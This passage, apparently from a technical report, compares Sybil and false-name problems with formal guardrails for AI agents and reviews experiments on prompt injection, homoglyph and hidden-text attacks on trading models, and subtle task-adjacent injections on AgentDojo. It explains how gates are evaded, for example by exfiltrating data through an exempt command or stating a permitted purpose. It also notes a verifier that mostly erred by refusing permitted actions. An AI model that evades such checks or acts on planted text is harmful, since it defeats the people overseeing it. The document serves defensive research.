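A system might check that different names belong to different machines by testing them itself or by having participants vouch for one another. *The Sybil Attack* (Douceur, 2002) examines both methods for networks of computers that belong to strangers. These networks often keep copies of a file on several machines so that one hostile machine can't destroy it. The protection disappears if the copies are all on one machine that uses several names, which Douceur calls a Sybil attack.

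His model favours the defenders. Every message reaches everybody within a limited time, an attacker can't block messages, and everyone can use encryption to prove that two messages came from the same name. But the defenders have no trusted authority or physical link to show that two names belong to different machines. An honest machine can only test newcomers itself or accept names vouched for by others it has already accepted.

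A test might demand that each name solve its own computing puzzle within a time limit, which one machine would struggle to do many times over. Douceur proves four limits on such methods:

- An attacker with $\rho$ times the resources of the weakest machine that can take part can pass as at least $\rho$ machines, rounded down.
- If the tests don't all happen at the same moment, a single attacker can pass as any number of machines, by reusing the same resources for each test.
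- If $q$ accepted names are enough to vouch for a new one, then $q$ attackers working together can create as many names as they like. So can a smaller group with enough resources.
- If honest machines don't coordinate when they run their tests, even the weakest attacker can get about one accepted name for every $q$ honest machines.

A network without an authority can stop false names only if its participants have nearly equal resources, they all run the tests at the same time, and more participants vouch for each name than there are failed or hostile machines in the whole system. Douceur considers these conditions unrealistic for a large network.

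A company's treasury can consult company registrars and other authorities, so the result doesn't imply that nobody can find A's aliases. The result does count against a registry that accepts a new issuer because existing entries refer to it, since someone could use enough false entries to get any number of others accepted.

Douceur also warns about authorities that designers rely on without noticing. One storage system named machines partly by their internet addresses, so its protection depended on the organisation that allocates those addresses. A change to internet addressing, proposed for privacy reasons, would have removed much of that protection even if the storage system stayed the same. An issuer list built on another firm's customer numbers would carry the same risk.

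### Making extra names worthless

Auction theorists have tried to do without the list by making extra names useless to the person who holds them. In *The Effect of False-name Bids in Combinatorial Auctions*, Yokoo, Sakurai and Matsubara (2002) study auctions in which people can bid on combinations of goods. They assume that each bidder has a set of names, such as email addresses, that no one else can use, and that the auctioneer doesn't know which names belong to the same bidder. They also assume that bidders know what the goods are worth to them and care only about what they receive and pay.

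The Vickrey–Clarke–Groves auction charges each winner the loss that their presence causes the other bidders. If bidders can't use false names, honest bidding is always their best strategy. Suppose one bidder values each of two goods at 7 and both at 14, while a rival wants only the pair and would pay 12. The first bidder wins both and pays 12, which is what the rival lost. If the same bidder instead enters under two names, each wanting one good for 7, the presence of each name reduces the value the other bidders get from 12 to 7. Each name therefore pays 5, and the bidder gets both goods for 10 instead of 12.

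This is a failure of subadditivity, with the price in place of the charge, since $12 > 5 + 5$. Yokoo and colleagues prove that no auction can repair it and still always give the goods to whoever values them most. Their argument works with the same numbers:

1. Suppose an auction did both, and take two separate bidders who each want one good for 7, against the rival who wants the pair for 12. The two should win, since 14 is more than 12.
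2. Each of them would still win after bidding anything above 5, and would never pay more than that bid. As honesty must be at least as good as any lower bid, neither can pay more than 5 when bidding 7.
3. One person who values each good at 7 could pose as these two bidders and pay at most 10. So the auction can't charge that person more than 10 for an honest bid under one name.
4. Now take someone who values each good at 5.5, and so both at 11. The rival should win. But by claiming to value each good at 7, this bidder wins both for at most 10, and lying has paid.

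The Vickrey–Clarke–Groves auction is safe against false names if new bidders never add more value when more bidders are already present. This holds, for example, when the goods are identical and each extra unit is worth no more to a bidder than the last. A bidder then never pays less by buying the same goods under two names instead of one. For auctions in general, Todo, Iwasaki and colleagues (2009) show that suitable payments can make false names useless exactly when the way the auction allocates goods meets a condition they call sub-additivity.

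The treasury can use only part of this, because its cap exists to limit concentration and a price that ignores names can't do that. The auction results also assume that nobody can impersonate another bidder, so they don't cover the case where the registry lists A's bonds under B, a real and separate issuer. Yokoo (2010), in *False-name-Proof Combinatorial Auction Mechanisms*, describes false-name bidding as a restricted form of collusion, in which the extra bidders have no interest of their own in the auction. That description would not cover separate companies that agree to hold debt for A.

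### Structuring and the proof of intent

Financial regulators addressed the splitting problem with rules about people rather than prices. US banks must report cash transactions above a certain size to the government. Anyone who stays below that threshold avoids the report, so people have a reason to divide their cash.

Section 5324 of Title 31 of the US Code makes it a crime to structure transactions "for the purpose of evading" the reporting requirement. Treasury regulations define structuring to include spreading sums over several banks or days, even if no bank receives more than the threshold on any one day. Banks have to add up a person's cash transactions within a business day, but only if they know the transactions are by or for the same person. The criminal offence doesn't depend on the bank's knowledge, so someone who structures deposits under ten names that no bank can connect still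 commits it.

In *Ratzlaf v. United States* (1994), the Supreme Court held that to convict someone of structuring, or splitting cash transactions to avoid reports, the government had to prove that he knew it was illegal. Waldemar Ratzlaf owed a Reno casino $160,000 and arrived with $100,000 in cash. After the casino told him that it had to report cash transactions above $10,000, he bought a series of cashier's cheques, each from a different bank and each for less than $10,000. Nobody disputed that he was avoiding the reports, but the Court required proof that he also knew structuring was illegal. Congress changed the law later that year, so prosecutors now have to prove that a defendant intended to evade the reports, but not that he knew structuring was a crime.

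Evidence of purpose might include a warning from a bank clerk, a change of amount after that warning, or a run of deposits just below the threshold with no business reason, but a gate usually has only the amounts. A shop that takes $9,000 in cash on most days leaves much the same record as someone dividing up a larger sum. An optimiser has no intent of its own. Whoever added false names to its registry may have had a purpose, but that purpose doesn't appear in the optimiser's inputs. Intent therefore works better as a ground for punishing that person afterwards than as a condition the gate can check.

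### Position limits and the proof of control

Limits on speculative positions in commodity futures are closer to the treasury's cap. A futures contract is an agreement to buy or sell something at a later date for a price fixed now. The limits restrict how many contracts one trader may hold across all accounts, since a trader with several accounts could otherwise hold the maximum in each.

Section 150.4 of Title 17 of the Code of Federal Regulations, which the Commodity Futures Trading Commission rewrote in 2016, requires a person to add together the positions in every account whose trading they control, directly or indirectly, and every account in which they hold an ownership interest of 10% or more. People who act under an agreement, even an unspoken one, count as one person. These rules apply without proof that anyone intended to evade a position limit.

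Ownership and control need different evidence. Share registers and partnership agreements show ownership. Control may appear in a power of attorney or in who gives the trading orders, and the only evidence of an unspoken agreement may be a pattern of matching trades. Each test covers cases the other misses. For example, only the control test covers a manager who trades for clients without owning their money.

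Anyone who owns 10% or more of an account generally counts all of its positions, so two people who own half each both count the whole. This overstates what each has at stake, which can block legitimate trades but doesn't let anyone exceed the limit. Under one exemption, a parent company can leave out a subsidiary's positions if it shows that the two trade independently, through arrangements such as separate trading systems, no shared traders, and written procedures that keep each from learning about the other's trades.

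The 10% line is itself a threshold on each item, so an investor can avoid it by holding 9% of each of many funds. The rule partly closes this gap by requiring people to add up positions in accounts or pools that follow substantially identical trading strategies. It leaves out an investor with small stakes in many funds that trade independently, because that investor has money in all of them but doesn't decide what any of them buys. A cap on possible losses, like the treasury's, couldn't make the same exception, because a company can lose money on a bond whether or not it controls the issuer.

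## Who assigns the values in published systems, and how often they err

Under the futures rules, traders have to work out which accounts count as theirs. When a gate or solver checks an AI agent, software has to supply the equivalent facts. In several published designs, that software is a language model, even where a mathematical proof covers the rules.

### A proven policy with a language model in front of it

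In VeriGuard, the system of Miculicich and colleagues, a language model writes the policy as a Python function, along with conditions that must hold before and after the function runs. It lists anything ambiguous for the user to settle, or picks the most plausible reading if no user is available. After a round of automatic tests, a program verifier called Nagini tries to prove

$$\{C_{\text{pre}}\}\; p\; \{C_{\text{post}}\}$$

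This means that if the conditions $C_{\text{pre}}$ hold when the policy $p$ starts, then $p$ finishes and the conditions $C_{\text{post}}$ hold afterwards. If the proof fails, the model revises the code.

The proof covers any arguments that meet the starting conditions, even false ones. A proven version of the treasury's cap would still accept an understated exposure. VeriGuard gets its arguments from a mapping $f: S \to P$, where $S$ is the agent's data and $P$ is the set of arguments the policy needs. Miculicich and colleagues use a language model for $f$, because the data may be free text and a mapping written in code would make the system less flexible.

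VeriGuard was tested on Agent Security Bench, a collection of attacks that includes prompt injection and poisoned memory. With Gemini 2.5 Flash as the agent, VeriGuard reduced the average attack success rate (the share of attacks that reach the attacker's goal) from 51.9% to zero. The rate was also zero with three other models.

That result is weak evidence about the mapping's accuracy. A simpler defence, in which a language model reads the same material and judges whether an action complies, also brought the rate to zero, although the agent then completed 40.2% of its tasks instead of 63.3%. When the researchers added VeriGuard's stages one at a time, the rate reached zero before the formal proof was added, so the proof could not lower it further. They describe the remaining difficulty as blocking only the malicious part of a plan, such as a particular tool. A policy can do that by recognising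 that a tool is irrelevant to the task, without mapping any amount or label correctly.

Two other tests come closer to measuring the mapping, because the policy had to apply rules about what each user may do. VeriGuard made no mistakes about which hospital databases a user's role allowed. On rules that bar certain users from certain web activities, it was right 95.1% to 97.2% of the time, depending on the model, and it erred mostly by refusing permitted actions. These figures combine errors in the policy with errors in the mapping, and nobody in either test was trying to falsify a value. Miculicich and colleagues warn that using a language model to interpret arguments for fixed code may not be enough against sophisticated attacks.

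### The airline checker's remaining errors

In Winston and colleagues' airline checker, GPT-4o extracts the values from the conversation and the proposed call, and GPT-4.1 plays both the agent and the customer.

If a tool is always allowed, its list of required variables is empty, and the checker lets calls to it through without running the solver. This makes sense for a tool that only looks up flights. But a person decides which tools are always allowed, and if they include a tool that can cause a forbidden effect, the agent could use it to cause that effect without being checked.

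The test used 50 customer-service tasks, 13 tools and a 1,242-word policy document, and the agent attempted each task four times. About half of the calls that changed something, such as a booking, were invalid without the checker, compared with 29% with it. Despite the small drop in correct changes, the agent's overall success rate rose slightly. The agent also became more consistent. Requiring success on all four attempts instead of one cut its success rate by 26% with the checker and 40% without it.

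The 29% may include failures other than GPT-4o extracting wrong values. An invalid call could also get through because a rule was missing or because the solver chose a convenient value for a free variable. Some calls may have complied with the policy but done something the task didn't require. The paper gives no breakdown. It also describes finding weak rules by running the benchmark and then repairing them, so the checker might do worse on a policy that nobody had tuned in this way.

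The researchers tried four ways of turning the policy into logic:

- A model that wrote the logic directly produced syntax errors and undefined symbols.
- A model that received the solver's error messages and tried again produced 50 to 60 lines that ran, but it left out many essential rules.
- AWS's automated reasoning tool produced about 600 lines. A language model acting as judge estimated that they covered 95% of the policy, but many rules were too weak, including the one that never prohibited late cancellations.
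- The version used in the test added special instructions to AWS's tool, followed by manual review and repair.

The early failures were easy to notice because the code didn't run, but in the later ones the code ran and allowed actions it should have blocked. Some of the manual repairs also involved the interpretation map, since people had to define missing variables and add conversions between time formats. A 24-hour cancellation rule doesn't work if the program compares a booking time and a current time that are in different formats.

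### Descriptions that decide what a variable means

The variable descriptions in AWS's product serve the same purpose as Jackson's designations, because the models use them to recognise what each variable stands for. AWS recommends that descriptions state units and cover boundary cases, such as setting tenure to zero for new hires. It also advises customers to remove near-duplicates, such as one variable for tenure in months and another for months of service. If the models put the employee's 18 months in one variable and the rule reads the other, the rule is applied without that value.

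Several models translate each text independently. The product's confidence score is the share of models whose translations are equivalent, and the customer sets the minimum share. If the score falls below that minimum, the product reports that the text is ambiguous and shows how the readings differ.

This is a good check for unclear wording, but agreement between models isn't evidence that a document is true. If a forged letter clearly states that an employee has worked for ten years, every model should translate this as 120 months, and the confidence score will be 1.0. AWS's warning about manipulated input also applies here.

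The fake doctor's note shows a different limit, since no variable records whether the note is genuine. An application that reads only the verdict would miss the problem, so AWS tells customers to also check the list of untranslated text. Adding such a variable helps when the student admits that the note is fake. The models have no source for the value if the student says nothing, and they receive a false value if the student lies.

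AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails add new policy refinement workflows* (June 2026) announced two ways to automate this work. One changes a policy until it passes tests the customer has written. The other rewrites variable descriptions and type definitions so that fewer translations are ambiguous, which means software can now edit part of the interpretation map.

This could well improve accuracy, because vague descriptions cause many errors. But the number of ambiguous results would also fall if a new description led every model to make the same wrong assumption. For example, if a revised description says that amounts are in thousands of dollars, the models will agree even when the company's reports use single dollars. The announcement gives no error rates that would show whether accuracy improves. Customers can at least keep the deployed system on a fixed, numbered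 version while they review changes to a draft, and they can keep some tests out of the workflow.

### Ordinary code in place of a model

In *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code*, Mondl, Maisel and Brock (2026) use language models to write the rules and ordinary code to supply most of the values. The rules are in Cedar, an open-source language from AWS for specifying who may do what. Gemini 3 Pro translated an 88-rule policy for an agent that handles medical records into Cedar. Cedar's tools then checked the translation for syntax errors and contradictions, and another model compared its meaning with the original.

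One rule limits a session to one patient. The code stores the first patient identifier in the session and compares later ones with it, so an attacker can't change the result by persuading a model. The agent still supplies other values. The policy allows it to retrieve records only for patient care, but the rule checks this by reading a "purpose" field that the agent fills in, so an agent with another purpose passes if it states the permitted one.

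Missing values are another problem. Mondl and colleagues block the action if the rule engine crashes, but their rules allow whatever they don't forbid, and many of the prohibitions apply only if a session record is present. Yes-or-no facts in that record start as "no". An unknown answer to "has the user confirmed this change?" therefore blocks the change, but an unknown answer to "does this call concern a different patient?" lets the call through. The right default depends on the rule, so a single default for all facts can't be safe.

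The code also has to simplify drug orders. An order may carry several codes for the same drug, but the program sends only the first to the rule. According to comments in the published rules, an order with several codes could pass for this reason, an earlier hand-written system behaved the same way, and the recorded test cases had one code each. Someone who chooses the input could exploit this simplification, even though it does no harm on the recorded cases.

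Mondl and colleagues tested their rules by replaying recorded conversations. In one set of 300 ordinary conversations, 89 included an attempt to change a medical record, and the rules blocked all 89. In another set, they blocked 85 of 86. The results show that the rules cover far more of the policy than the 23 rules an earlier team wrote by hand. They don't show accuracy, since a gate that refused every change would score 100%. Two rules that require the user's confirmation account for much of the blocking, and an agent in a recording can't respond to a refusal by asking for confirmation. The researchers say they measured coverage, not whether the agent remained useful.

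### How far a proof can reach

All of these designs enforce limits outside the model, as *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* advises. The paper argues that persistent attackers have repeatedly beaten defences that depend on a model's judgement, and that small changes to a model's input can change its behaviour. It adds that people can read an explicit policy and check it against a specification, and can tighten it without losing existing prohibitions as long as the policy's meaning stays fixed.

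That proviso matters here because someone who relabels A's bonds changes what the treasury's cap applies to without changing the cap itself. In a less subtle case from the paper, a coding agent needed approval for many commands that could send data to unknown places, but one command for testing network connections was exempt, and an attacker used it to send data out.

Ideally, a policy in ordinary language and its formal version would allow and forbid the same actions in every possible situation. But nobody can compare the two until somebody has specified what the terms refer to, such as which data are sensitive and which websites are trusted. The paper calls this "grounding" and lists it as an open research problem, along with checking reliably whether the two versions agree and limiting how far they can differ. It therefore treats outside enforcement as necessary but leaves open how to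 ensure that the bindings are correct.

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Secure Agent Guardrail*, claim more. Their system requires the agent to state each action in a fixed format. A program with no language model in it translates the action into logic, and a solver then checks the formula

$$C = s \wedge [\![\, j \,]\!] \wedge \Phi_{\text{safe}}$$

Here $s$ is the current state, $[\![\, j \,]\!]$ is the translated action and $\Phi_{\text{safe}}$ is the set of invariants. If the formula has no solution, the system blocks the action. Their theorem is that if the starting state satisfies the invariants, so does every state the agent can reach.

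The proof considers one action at a time. If the system blocks the action, the state doesn't change, so the invariants still hold. If the solver finds a solution, the proof must show that a consistent formula implies a safe state in the world. It does this by assuming "Structured Intent Fidelity". The printed statement of this assumption explains why it is needed but doesn't define what it requires. In the proof, it means that the real execution matches the verified logic and has no effects that the logic leaves out, which comes close to assuming the soundness condition. The state and the action must also leave no relevant variable free, since otherwise a solution might exist only because the solver picked a convenient value for that variable.

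A second assumption is that the model can't alter the invariants or the state variables. This keeps a misbehaving agent from changing its own limits, but it doesn't help if a registry outside the system supplied a false value for the state.

Within these assumptions, the design has two real advantages. The program takes the amount from the call that will actually run and ignores the agent's own account of what it is doing. An agent therefore can't have one amount checked and send another. The system also keeps a running total. In one experiment the agent may send at most 500 in a day. If $o_t$ is the total sent so far and $a_t$ is the next transfer, then

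$$o_{t+1} = o_t + a_t, \qquad o_{t+1} \le 500$$

This caps the total, so it resists attempts to evade it by splitting a transfer into smaller ones. The system made the right decision in every case with five models, and a sixth model produced no valid runs. A conventional gate that checked each transfer separately was right only 50% of the time with four of those five models. Wu and colleagues describe the experiments as illustrations of the mechanism, not as a statistical test.

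If the planted invoice that Girrens and Wang describe asks for 400, the agent proposes to send 400 to the account printed on it. The program reads the amount correctly from the call, and the invariant holds because the total is 400. The money still goes to the attacker. The theorem remains true because no invariant covers who owns the account.

Adding a variable for the account's owner would require a source for the owner's name, and the theorem assumes that such values are correct. The guarantee is strongest for facts that the system creates itself. In a second experiment, the system marked a session once the agent had read a confidential database, and then refused every attempt to move to the public internet. It didn't need an outside source to establish that the agent had read the database, because the system itself had carried out the request.

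Wu and colleagues concede much of this in their discussion. They say that the verifier proves that the stated rules are not violated, but not that behaviour is safe, and that attackers may evade the fixed format in more open settings. They recommend the approach for a limited list of non-negotiable rules. Such a system can fairly be called "provably secure" only if the assumption about fidelity is stated too.

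### Errors without an attacker

None of these tests separately measures how often a value or a variable is wrong. Research on optimisation modelling comes closer, because experts compare a problem stated in ordinary language with the variables and code a language model wrote for it.

Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *OptArgus*, gave 484 problems to 13 models, some general-purpose and some trained specially for the task, and had specialists label all 6,292 results. A result could contain more than one kind of error.

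| Part with an error | Results affected | Share of all results | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variables | 1,126 | 17.9% | A count of whole items may take fractional values |
| Solver code | 675 | 10.7% | The code omits a constraint that the written model includes |
| Constraints | 571 | 9.1% | "Exactly two" becomes "at most two" |
| Objective | 92 | 1.5% | A wrong sign reverses the goal |

Errors were most common in the variables, and wrong objectives were rare. This supports the view that models usually identify the user's goal correctly and more often misidentify the quantities. But the variable category covers which variables exist, what kinds of numbers they may take and how they are indexed, for instance by product or by month, so 17.9% isn't the share of false bindings. A fractional number of lorries is an error of this type even if every figure taken from the text is correct. If the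 code drops an index, so that limits for separate months become one limit, that counts as an error in the solver code.

The sample is also less informative than its size suggests. A confusing problem can cause errors in all 13 models, so the 6,292 results aren't independent. They combine results from strong and weak models, whereas a company would use one model and might have a specialist review its output.

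Checking the final answer doesn't reliably reveal these errors. For some models, up to 31.1% of the results that reached the correct optimal value still contained an error. In the treasury example, if A's securities pay less than B's, the optimiser buys none of A's, so leaving out the cap on A doesn't change the answer. The missing cap starts to matter when A's return rises above B's.

Li and colleagues also built an automatic detector that divides the work among specialised language-model agents. It wrongly flagged about 15% of correct results. Its F1 score for detecting variable errors was 0.495, compared with 0.328 for a single agent, where a score of 1 means finding every error with no false alarms. A second model can therefore help a human reviewer, but this one missed or misreported too much to replace one.

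*SemOPT* separates errors that stop the code or leave the solver without a solution from errors that produce an answer to the wrong problem. The second kind was more common on IndustryOR, a set of harder industrial problems. After three rounds of reviewing its own work, the model had fixed 66.7% of the first kind but only 21.4% of the second. Models have trouble correcting the second kind because a program that uses the wrong quantity returns an ordinary number instead of an error message.

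SemOPT trains a separate model to judge whether the code matches the description and searches for alternatives when the score is low. This raised accuracy on IndustryOR from 47.6% to 64.3%, with GPT-4.1 Nano, a small model, writing the code. Accuracy on two easier sets was above 96%. The IndustryOR percentages fit a test set of only 42 problems, so 64.3% would be 27 correct answers, with a standard 95% confidence interval of about 49% to 77%. The results support the claim that difficult descriptions cause many more errors than simple ones, but they can't give a precise rate for either, and a larger model might do better. SemOPT also counts an answer as correct if the optimal value matches, which would let some faulty optimization models through, based on Li and colleagues' evidence.

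The same shortcut creates a further risk when a system learns from its successes. *AlphaOPT* (Kong, Qu and colleagues, 2025) keeps a library of modelling lessons, each with a statement of when it applies. When the model fails on a problem, it retries until a program reaches the known optimal value, and the system draws a lesson from that program. Accuracy rose from 65% to 72% as the number of training problems went from 100 to 300.

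Kong and colleagues consider a program that reaches the right value very likely to be valid, and usually it will be. But if it reached that value with a misdefined variable, the library may store the mistake as a lesson. Their later check might not catch it, because the system tests the new lesson by solving the same problem again and checking the same value. The lessons are in readable text, so a specialist could review them before anyone relies on the library for real limits.

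These problems also differ from the treasury's daily work. They are self-contained exercises whose stated facts are true by definition, so the tests measure how well a model chooses variables and constraints. A treasury would write its optimisation model once, and people could check it carefully. The treasury would then bind new prices, holdings and issuer names every day, and these samples don't show how many of those bindings would be false.

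### From an error rate to an attack

Even a perfectly measured rate of accidental errors wouldn't give the attack success rate, because it is an average over the inputs that ordinary users send, whereas an attacker chooses the input.

Suppose a model misreads exposure in 2% of ordinary reports, overstating it in half of those cases and understating it in the other half. Overstating exposure can't cause a breach, and most understatements don't either, because the company is far below its cap. The chance of an accidental breach on any one purchase is therefore much lower than 2%.

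An attacker who knows that the company is near its cap faces different odds. If each of 100 slightly different reports has an independent 1% chance of being understated, the chance that at least one is understated is

$$1 - 0.99^{100} \approx 63\%$$

This attacker relies only on luck. A more capable one would look for wording that the model misreads every time, and then the average error rate on ordinary reports would not predict the result.

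The attacker may not need the model to make a mistake. If a registry lists A's bonds under B, a model that copies the registry perfectly will have an extraction error rate of zero but bind every one of those bonds to the wrong issuer. More accurate extraction can even help the attacker, since a less accurate model might occasionally fail to copy the false entry.

A high error rate also doesn't prove that an attack is easy. A model that often confuses whole and fractional quantities may still copy issuer names reliably, and confusing quantities in this way doesn't help an attacker who wants more of A's debt in the portfolio. Measuring how often an attack succeeds requires a test in which someone tries to make a particular value wrong in the direction that defeats the limit.

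## Experiments in which attackers change values and names instead of instructions

Trading systems that read the news are convenient to test this way because outsiders write much of what the systems read, and a simulation on past prices can convert each error into an amount of money.

### Company names that stop matching

Rizvani, Apruzzese and Laskov (2026), in *Adversarial News and Lost Profits*, built a system that trades ten large American stocks once a day. One program forecasts each stock's next price. A language model reads headlines, works out which company each one concerns, and scores its sentiment from −1 for bad news to 1 for good news. The system averages each company's scores, smooths them over seven days and combines them with the price forecast:

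$$\Sigma = w_p\,\Delta + w_n\,\bar{s}$$

Here $\Delta$ is the forecast fractional change in price, $\bar{s}$ is the smoothed sentiment, and the two weights add up to 1. The system buys if $\Sigma$ is above a fixed threshold, bets on a fall if $\Sigma$ is below the negative of that threshold, and otherwise holds cash. The attacker can change the headlines about one company on one day, but not the weights, the threshold or the prices.

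The simulation covered 14 months from February 2024 and started with $1 million. Without an attack, the system returned 19.2%, compared with 7.9% for a version that ignored the news.

The first attack replaces letters in the company's name with look-alikes from another alphabet, so the name looks normal to a person but the software receives different characters. In the main system, which used FinBERT, a language model for financial text, accuracy at recognising the company fell from 90.0% to 0.9%. Rizvani and colleagues also report that 99.1% of 6,012 altered headlines failed to match, but this figure appears to include headlines that the system couldn't match before the attack.

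This attack hardly affected sentiment. On 1 August 2024, the system recognised NVIDIA in eight of nine headlines before the change and in none afterwards, but no sentiment score changed sign.

The second attack leaves the name unchanged and adds a short phrase about bad business news. The web page hides this phrase from human readers. Of the same nine NVIDIA headlines, seven went from positive to negative, and the two that were already negative became more negative. Across the whole test, the phrase reversed the sentiment FinBERT assigned to 65.6% of headlines.

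Rizvani and colleagues repeated both attacks with nine other models. These are the results for eight of the ten models:

| Model | Company recognised, no attack | Company recognised, look-alike letters | Sentiment reversed by hidden text |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 96.7% | 88.4% | 40.0% |
| GPT-5 | 94.5% | 50.0% | 43.0% |
| o3 Pro | 95.0% | 46.4% | 86.4% |
| GPT-4o | 94.9% | 36.0% | 45.0% |
| FinGPT | 93.2% | 12.8% | 84.0% |
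| Gemini Pro 1.5 | 91.3% | 12.1% | 86.0% |
| FinLLaMA | 90.9% | 11.2% | 85.0% |
| FinBERT | 90.0% | 0.9% | 65.6% |

A model's resistance to one attack is a poor predictor of its resistance to the other. GPT-4o lost more names than o3 Pro, but hidden text reversed GPT-4o's sentiment about half as often as o3 Pro's. Accuracy without an attack is an even worse predictor, since all eight models recognised at least 90% of the unaltered names.

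With FinBERT, a single day of look-alike letters lowered the 14-month return by 3.67 percentage points on average, and a single day of hidden text lowered it by 3.18. The largest reduction was 17.7 points. The paper's abstract describes the 17.7 points as a reduction in annual returns, but the figure is cumulative over the 14 months. Some attacks raised the return, one of them by 4.58 points. With o3, the average change in either direction was only 0.5 points for look-alike letters and 0.7 for hidden text.

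The exact losses probably reflect this simulation more than real trading firms. One wrong trade changes how much cash is available for the next, so a small error can have large effects later. Both attacks did worst on the same stock and day, Tesla on 28 February 2024, with losses of the same size. This suggests that the loss came from one wrong trade near the start of the simulation, and that the size of the error in the sentiment score mattered little.

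The failures to recognise a company matter more for invariants than the shifts in sentiment. False sentiment changes what the system tries to buy, but a correct cap on exposure would still hold. When a name no longer matches, the system fails to link an item to the company it belongs to, much as a false label removes A's bonds from the treasury's exposure to A. But in this experiment the unlinked items were news stories, and the system had no exposure cap. If the name on a holding didn't match, the result would depend on how the system handles unmatched names.

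Rizvani and colleagues also wrote a short program that changes the substituted letters back before the model reads them. The program stopped every look-alike attack they had tested and took less than a tenth of a second per headline. The program doesn't cover every possible substitution, and some are hard to undo safely. A vertical bar can pass for a lower-case L, for example, but real headlines also use vertical bars as separators. None of the four common web-scraping libraries they examined standardises characters by default, and only one strips hidden text. Of 27 finance practitioners they surveyed, 24 thought it at least somewhat realistic that manipulated news could cause a wrong trade.

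### Why a strict policy resists instructions better than false news

Wang and Saxena (2026), in *Fake News, Real Crashes*, planted ordinary sentences that anyone could read. Their trading agent makes one call to GPT-4o-mini, a small model, for each decision. Its prompt sets a policy of following price trends. The agent receives prices, technical indicators (numbers calculated from past prices), its current position and the news, and returns an action and a number of shares. The attacker can post text to public sources used by the agent's news feed, but can't see or change the prompt.

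The experiment compared two kinds of planted text. Injected instructions told the agent to ignore its policy, for example, or claimed authority over it. Injected information made false claims about a company or its stock. An attack succeeded if the agent's action or number of shares differed from its decision on the same data without the planted text. When the decision was repeated 150 times with nothing planted, it never changed, so random variation doesn't explain the results.

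The main comparison used 15 American stocks, with 3,750 runs for false information and 3,000 for instructions. Variations on the experiment brought the total to about 10,000 decisions.

| Planted text | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| A specific false fact, such as an executive's arrest | 79.1% |
| False technical indicators | 64.8% |
| One claim attributed to several sources | 61.6% |
| A selective set of evidence | 52.5% |
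| A change of mood, with no facts | 50.7% |
| **All false information** | **61.7%** |
| Claims of authority over the agent | 22.8% |
| Instructions to ignore or replace its task | 16.9% |
| Attempts to bypass its policy | 8.9% |
| Attempts to misuse tools | 6.7% |
| **All injected instructions** | **13.8%** |

The agent had no tools, so attempts to misuse them couldn't work as intended. Excluding those attempts raises the success rate for instructions to 16.2%, still far below the rate for false information.

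Wang and Saxena attribute the gap to whether the text conflicts with the agent's policy, which sets a fixed objective and requires the agent to treat news as evidence. An instruction to drop the objective conflicts with the policy, so an agent that follows its policy closely will ignore it. A false report that the chief executive has been arrested doesn't conflict with the policy, and if it were true, selling could well be the right decision under that policy. The agent therefore follows its rules when it acts on the false report, as the treasury's gate does when it checks a false exposure figure.

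This explanation also fits the results for false technical indicators, which changed 91% of decisions when the agent would otherwise have held, but only 12% when it would have bought. In the second case, the real indicators in the agent's data supported buying and contradicted the false ones. A specific false fact changed 69% and 100% of decisions in the two cases, because the agent had no data that could contradict it.

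Requiring stronger evidence before a trade gave some protection against false news, although it can't establish whether the evidence is true. Across five stocks, the attack's average success rate was 70% under an aggressive setting and 28% under a conservative one. Under the conservative setting, the rate fell to zero on the three stocks the agent would otherwise have held, but was still 70% on the two it would have bought.

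The size of the main gap is less certain than its direction. In the main experiment, the planted news was labeled as adversarial, and some models may have dismissed it for that reason. When Wang and Saxena put 12 of their strongest false reports into the feed without a label, the success rate rose from 34% to 60% with GPT-4o-mini and from 0% to 46% with Claude Sonnet 4.6. They didn't repeat this test with instructions, so nobody knows how much better those would have done without a label. The instructions were also fixed phrases that had not been tuned against this agent, but the false news had not been tuned either, and two of the false reports changed the decision on all 15 stocks every time.

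When a false story about one company appeared unchanged in another company's feed, it altered only 7% of decisions. So the agent did usually check one binding, which company a story was about, even though it couldn't tell whether the story was true. This protection relies on the agent knowing which names belong to which company, so it would probably not help if an attacker had changed the record that links them.

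The 62% success rate measures how readily a model accepts a false fact, not how often attackers get past an invariant. Getting a false fact accepted is only the first step in attacking a limit that depends on such facts. In a separate simulation, each false report of good news led the agent to commit about $16,000 of its $20,000 in buying power. A $1,000 cap on any one stock would have stopped most of that, because the false news didn't change the recorded size of the purchase.

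### Small changes to a correct payment

Debenedetti and colleagues introduced the AgentDojo benchmark in 2024 to test whether agents can do useful work while reading tool results that an attacker may have altered. Its four settings are banking, Slack messaging, travel and office work. Designers have tested defences such as NOMOS, Progent and CaMeL on it.

In one banking task, the user asks the agent to set up a recurring payment to a new account for the amount they usually pay for Spotify. The agent finds the figure, 50, in recent transactions and schedules the payment. The attacker has sent the user a small transfer and written its subject line, which appears in the transactions the agent reads.

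AgentDojo's attacks on this setting have goals unrelated to the task, such as changing the user's password. Gong, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested goals that look almost like the right answer in *On Task, Off Track*. For this payment, one planted instruction is to send 51 instead of 50, and another is to send the correct amount a day late. They class the first as harmful and the second as merely incorrect.

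They gave each model three attempts at each point where an agent read planted text, and counted a success if any attempt worked. The results on AgentDojo were:

| Model | Unrelated goal | Incorrect version of the task | Harmful version of the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 1.5% | 7.5% | 2.8% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 1.5% | 10.9% | 4.1% |
| Kimi K3 | 1.5% | 16.4% | 8.3% |
| Meta-SecAlign-70B | 1.6% | 21.5% | 5.2% |
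| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2.3% | 32.4% | 5.7% |
| GLM-5.3 | 4.4% | 27.6% | 12.8% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 5.9% | 32.2% | 8.3% |

Developers trained Meta-SecAlign-70B specifically to resist prompt injection. Planted instructions unrelated to its task almost never worked, but at about a fifth of the points where the model read planted text, at least one of the three attempts to make it do the task incorrectly succeeded.

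The same pattern appeared in 1,399 tasks without tools, such as answering questions about a document, summarising it or completing code. Attack success rates ranged from 0.3% to 15.5% when the attacker's goal was unrelated to the task and from 9.6% to 51.3% when the goal was an incorrect version of the task. Every model was more vulnerable to the second kind of attack. Gong and colleagues excluded errors that the model also made without an attack. In a sample of these tasks, human reviewers agreed with the automatic judgement of success 91% to 93% of the time.

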